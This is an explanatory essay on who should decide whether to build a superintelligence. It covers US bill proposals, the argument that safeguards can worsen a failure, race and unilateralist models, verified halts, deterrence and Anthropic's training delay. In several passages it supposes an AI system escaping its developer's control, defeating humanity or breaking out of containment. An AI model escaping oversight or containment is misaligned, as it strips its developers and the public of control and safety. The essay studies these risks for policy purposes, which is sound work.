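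Several proposals would change who makes the decision. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, either before Congress or in draft, that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Anthropic has also circulated its own bill, which the law firm Baker Botts summarises in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

| Proposal | Who would set the safety standard | Who could stop a model |
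|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The government | The Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator, through a licensing system | The regulator, by refusing approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Nobody, as there would be no binding federal standard | The government, if the model is dangerous |
| Anthropic's draft | Mainly the companies, in published safety plans that outsiders review | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |

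Anthropic's draft has the most concrete threshold. A judge could halt a model if it posed a foreseeable risk of soon causing over $1 billion of damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. This is far less harm than the defeat of humanity, but the government would have to prove the danger. If a superintelligence behaved perfectly in every test, the government would have no evidence to show the judge until too late. A safety margin would instead require the developer to show that the system is well short of dangerous, and MONITOR's licensing system is closer to that.

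The SAFE AI Act would come closest to requiring margins in capability and time. Officials could make companies limit how fast their models' abilities grow or how many resources go into developing them, and keep a specified amount of human oversight. This would in effect let the government forbid fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. If ability kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 14-fold in that time, so a margin that looked generous when Congress passed the law could be gone before officials had the power to enforce it.

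Other proposals leave the standard to technical bodies or to future negotiation. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for AI that could cause catastrophic harm, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that in late November, Amodei suggested mandatory safety thresholds and a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. At AISI's February rate, 90 days is about two-thirds of a doubling, and the six-week training delay that Anthropic announced at the same time is less than a third. Neither is long enough to make up for tests that miss half of a model's ability.

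Whoever sets the limit would need to say how much risk is acceptable before knowing which system it will apply to. A company that chooses its safety margin after building a superintelligence will be under heavy pressure to choose one that the system already meets. Government officials would also face pressure, from companies and from fear of foreign rivals, but they would at least answer to some of the people at risk.

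### Could safeguards make the fall worse?

A larger safety margin may not always be better, even if we ignore the resources it requires. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that safeguards themselves can be dangerous. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so a kind onlooker should refuse, so that she breaks a few bones instead of dying.

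Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point. Cappelen and colleagues have in mind one that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. With safeguards, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

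Together, these premises imply that people should not provide safeguards. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle, to make supporters of AI safety say which premise they reject. They don't apply it to all safety measures. For instance, labelling medicines in a hospital doesn't make the medicines more dangerous over time.

An optimist rejects the first premise and expects safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this, partly because safeguards depend on fallible people and devices, and because safety will sometimes fall behind. Both reasons reappear in *AI Survival Stories*. They add that near-perfect safety gets harder to achieve because it requires ever more precision, whereas doing damage requires none.

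These are real obstacles, but they don't make failure certain, and the argument depends heavily on certainty. Suppose that failure is certain without safeguards, and that with them it has a probability *q* and does *k* times as much damage. Safeguards then reduce the average damage whenever *q* × *k* is less than 1. If failure would be ten times as bad, safeguards are worth having as long as they bring its probability below 10%. Once a failure would mean permanent defeat, a later one is not much worse, so anything that makes it less likely is a gain. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that a climber who is already high enough to die from a fall loses nothing by going higher, but they doubt that AI has any such limit, because a hostile system could do worse than kill everyone.

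Others might accept that failure will come and try to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary measures of this kind, such as antiviral drugs. But they expect that limiting the damage from a very powerful AI would be even harder than preventing it, since it is much easier to throw a stone into a pond than to undo the ripples. Such measures might also delay failures until AI was stronger. They concede that their argument applies less fully to safeguards that both make failure less likely and reduce the harm if it happens. Reliable backups may do this for present-day AI, but it is hard to think of a safeguard that would still help after a superintelligence had won.

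The remaining replies reject the focus on the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and the police can prevent only the first attack. Saving the village makes the first disaster 15 times as large, but it is obviously right, because 2,000 fewer people die. Cappelen and colleagues accept this when the later attacks are certain, but answer that later AI disasters are not certain and that a small early one might lead people to take precautions against them. AI that seemed safe might also attract more money and bring a final catastrophe closer.

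That answer has some merit, since the Piper Alpha disaster did lead to safety cases being required for oil platforms. But allowing a disaster in the hope that it would teach the right lesson would be a terrible policy, because thousands of people would die and others might still ignore the lesson. Tests, near-miss reports and outside reviews can provide some of the same warning without the deaths.

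The third premise is true only of safeguards that lead developers to build something more powerful than they otherwise would. A rule that the climber must stop at four feet is also a safeguard, and it makes a high fall less likely. A margin in capability works the same way if developers respect it. Containment, as the bet uses it, is much more like the chalk. Cautious developers might build a superintelligence whose goals they didn't trust, but only if they were confident in their barriers. If the barriers then failed, the system they failed to contain would be the most powerful anyone had ever built.

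## Does the answer change if someone else will take the bet?

A developer could accept that containment might fail and still build a superintelligence, because it believes a less careful rival would otherwise build one first. If that is right, refusing the bet doesn't keep humanity out of danger, and the developer has to compare the risk from its own system with the risk from the rival's.

### Building first

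The argument for building first goes like this:

1. If the careful developer stays out, a careless one will probably build a superintelligence.
2. The careful developer's system would be less likely to defeat humanity.
3. By competing, the careful developer has a good chance of finishing first.
4. So competing lowers the total risk.

Let *C* be the risk of defeat from the careful developer's system and *D* the risk from the careless one's. Let *q* be the chance that the careless developer succeeds if the careful one stays out, and *w* the chance that the careful developer wins if it competes. Suppose that if both compete, one of them is certain to succeed and the other then stops. The two totals are

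risk if the careful developer stays out = *q* × *D*

risk if it competes = *w* × *C* + (1 − *w*) × *D*

For illustration, let *C* be 20%, *D* 40% and *w* 50%, and suppose the careless developer is certain to succeed if left alone. Competing then lowers the total risk from 40% to 30%. Each of the other rows in the table changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Risk if the careful developer stays out | Risk if it competes |
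|---|---|---|
| Everything as above | 40% | 30% |
| It has only a 10% chance of winning | 40% | 38% |
| Its system is no safer than the rival's | 40% | 40% |
| Competition makes both hurry (*C* = 30%, *D* = 60%) | 40% | 45% |
| Left alone, the rival would succeed only 60% of the time | 24% | 30% |
| The loser carries on and builds a superintelligence too | 40% | 52% |

The argument therefore holds only if the company has a real lead, is safer than its rivals and puts little added pressure on them. American AI companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another or 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Amodei in WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A company three months ahead can spend at most three months on extra precautions before a rival catches up.

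Yudkowsky and Soares reject the assumption about safety. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on their book's website, they argue that nobody knows how to make an AI do what its operators intend, so it doesn't matter whether good or bad people build it. In the formula, *C* and *D* would both be close to 100%. That goes too far if careful work reduces the risk at all, but the reduction has to outweigh the risk added by any hurry the competition causes.

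Some evidence suggests that a leader can make its rivals less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a two-player race in which they chose between safe and unsafe development, and found that falling behind drove players toward unsafe development. A game is only weak evidence about companies, but Amodei also concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead accelerates the field.

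The table's last row matters most to anyone relying on containment. An aligned superintelligence might help stop a careless rival or defend people against the rival's system. A developer that doesn't trust its system's goals can't safely give it the power to do either. Finishing first would then leave the world with two dangerous systems instead of one.

The argument also sets no upper limit on risk. A developer whose system had a 39% chance of defeating humanity could use the argument to justify building it if a rival's system had a 40% chance. Several companies could each believe they were the most careful, and most of them would be wrong.

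Amodei makes a different case for Anthropic's existence, which is that the company lowers total risk by showing that responsible practices are possible. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He says that when new employees tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a safety practice, those companies become more interested in the practice. This lowers *D* in the formula. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race, and that this harm outweighs the benefit if even Anthropic's best practices are inadequate. Amodei accepts that the approach works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, so his argument supports staying in the industry more than it supports staying in the lead.

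### Do the others want to slow down?

People often describe the AI race as a coordination problem, in which every company would like to slow down but none dares to do it alone. If that is right, a binding agreement would give all of them what they want.

Karnofsky thinks this is mostly wrong. In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he says many participants don't want to slow down, because they don't believe in the risks or don't mind them. He says that if Anthropic left the race, its rivals would be delighted and find it easier to recruit. He expects that if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly and the overall result would be worse. Karnofsky has a large financial interest in this conclusion, since he works at Anthropic and his wife co-founded it, but that doesn't make it false.

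Some of the evidence has changed since then. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, note that after Amodei called for slower development in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk voiced support. The paper's model also shows how restraint could be in companies' own interest. In it, two firms each choose how fast to advance, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is stable but lasting joint restraint is not. Both can be stable at intermediate risk, and when the risk is high, restraint is stable but all-out racing no longer is.

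But firms respond to the risk they believe in, so a company that thinks the danger is tiny will race even if the danger is large. Public support for slowing down also doesn't commit anyone to doing it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) points out that the accord six companies signed with President Trump in September sets no limit on speed. Some companies might slow down if they could check that their competitors were doing so, while others would have to be forced. Karnofsky himself sees no way to reach low risk without government policy that applies to everyone.

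### The unilateralist's curse

Several well-meaning developers can be more dangerous than one, even if none of them wants to race. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each acts only if it believes the action would be good overall. If *N* members judge independently, and each has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a bad action to be good, then

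P(at least one goes ahead) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging the bet safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. To keep the group's chance down to 10%, each developer could be wrong only about 2% of the time.

When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everybody. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the 19th century, but only one had to do it. Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought rabbits could do little harm, imported a dozen or two in 1859. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

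AI developers' mistakes would not be fully independent, because they read the same research. If all five always made the same mistakes, the chance of at least one making a mistake would be 10% instead of 41%. But people who think superintelligence is too dangerous are less likely to start a company to build it, so those in a position to launch a superintelligence are probably more optimistic than experts in general.

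Bostrom and colleagues propose that members of such a group should hold back more than they would alone. They could share their evidence, follow a majority vote, or demand stronger evidence before acting. If five developers judge independently and each errs 10% of the time, a majority would wrongly approve the bet only about 0.9% of the time. Even without a vote, if four competent rivals have seen the same evidence and decided not to launch, the fifth developer should suspect that it has made a mistake.

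One objection is that much progress has come from people who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also recognise the opposite problem, in which any member of a group can block something good. If each of five developers could veto a safe launch and independently had a 10% chance of wrongly doing so, the group would block it 41% of the time. However, a wrongful veto can be reversed, unlike a wrongful launch.

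### A model of the race

The unilateralist's curse comes from honest mistakes. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, show how competition can make developers take risks knowingly. Their model has these parts:

- *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI.
- Each team has an ability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*.
- Each chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
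- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, because precautions slow it down.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to all of them.

At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where none can do better by changing its own level of safety.

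Suppose first that nobody knows any team's ability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds *ε* to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

If this is more than 1, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise, doubling the number of teams halves the level of safety. The table applies the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* to teams whose ability ranges from 0 to 2, a range in which ability matters more than cutting corners.

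| What each team knows | Disaster with two teams | Disaster with five teams | Disaster with five teams at half the enmity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Every team's ability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity between them usually increase the danger. Knowing each other's abilities also adds to it, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. When every team's ability is public and enmity is 1, the winner's level of safety equals its lead, up to the maximum of 1. A lead of 0.3 then means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster. The case for building first therefore depends heavily on having a large lead.

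As an exception to the result about the number of teams, extra teams can reduce the risk if teams know only their own ability and ability matters far more than cutting corners. With ability ranging from 0 to 10 and full enmity, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

The result about knowledge depends on teams choosing their safety level once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms instead watch each other and keep adjusting their speed. Hidden progress then makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that rivals compete less if they discover that they are far apart, and harder if they discover that they are close. Openness about capabilities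 is therefore most useful as part of an agreement to slow down, since without one it could make a close race worse.

### A verified international halt

Governments could try to stop anyone from taking the bet. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on developing more powerful AI. In their book they propose gathering the necessary chips where observers from several countries can monitor them, and suggest a limit as low as eight of the best 2024 chips for anyone outside the system. They think stopping might not be very hard once world leaders understand the danger.

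An imperfect halt can still be better than building first. In the example with the careless rival, a halt with an 80% chance of holding would lower the total risk from 40% to 8%, well below the 30% from competing. But the developers most willing to cheat might also be the most reckless. If a cheat's system had a 90% chance of defeating humanity, the total risk would be 18%, or 45% if the halt had only a 50% chance of holding.

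Verifying a halt would get harder with time. Large data centres are difficult to hide, but better methods let developers do more with fewer chips. If the number of chips needed halved every year, a project that takes 100,000 today would take about 100 in ten years. A lasting halt would therefore have to restrict some research as well as hardware, and research is harder to inspect.

Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he instead proposes placing outside evaluators in each company, then setting common limits among democracies, and then attempting global coordination. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate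 a slowdown with China. If China seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing.

Lifland's main reason is that making the risk very small would require slowing progress for many years, far longer than America's lead over China. That is a strong objection to any plan that relies on American companies alone. But the short lead also limits how long America could pause during negotiations, since China could catch up within about a year unless it slowed down too. So far the White House has announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is a much smaller step than letting inspectors into data centres.

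### Deterrence between states

States could also stop one another by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert operations or cyberattacks and if necessary by attacking data centres. Knowing this, no state would try. The name recalls the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, but the threat is to disable a project before it succeeds rather than to retaliate after an attack.

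Deterrence needs less trust than a treaty, because a state doesn't have to believe its rivals' promises. It also reverses the unilateralist's curse, in which any one optimist can launch a superintelligence. Under deterrence, any one worried state with the means to attack could block the launch.

Deterrence requires rivals to recognise a dangerous project in time, and AI research is much harder to see than a missile silo. If a few weeks of automated research were enough to reach superintelligence, they might notice too late. A state that feared this would have a reason to strike early. It might hit a harmless project, and the country it attacked might have nuclear weapons. Governments could lower that danger by agreeing in advance which projects would provoke an attack and allowing some inspection, but this would require much of what a verified halt requires.

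### Slowing down alone

A single company can slow down without others agreeing to do the same. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied by January. He called six weeks "substantial" because the leading companies are so closely matched.

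According to Lifland, the AI Futures Project's model implies that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a fifteenth of the six weeks. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true effect is slightly larger.

Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Lifland expects the wait to achieve more if the company keeps it up throughout the period when AI takes over AI research. Continuing the wait that long would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

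Outsiders can't easily check such promises. The blog Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic has begun to let in evaluators, who could help if they were free to report what they saw. In September, after some slowdowns, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the whole frontier needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions.

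In Gan's model, a shared rule reduces risk much more than one company's restraint. The model has three equal companies and a 75% chance of catastrophe if all of them race. If one company cuts its research to the level that would be best for the three together, the other two slow down somewhat and the risk falls to 57%. If all three follow the same rule, it falls to 6%, so the lone company achieves only 27% of the possible reduction. These figures are not forecasts, because the 75% is an assumption taken from an AI Futures Project scenario. Karnofsky is also less hopeful about rivals, which he expects to press ahead rather than slow down.

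Slowing down alone could still be worthwhile if it gives a company time to fix a real weakness or shows legislators that a rule is practical. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.
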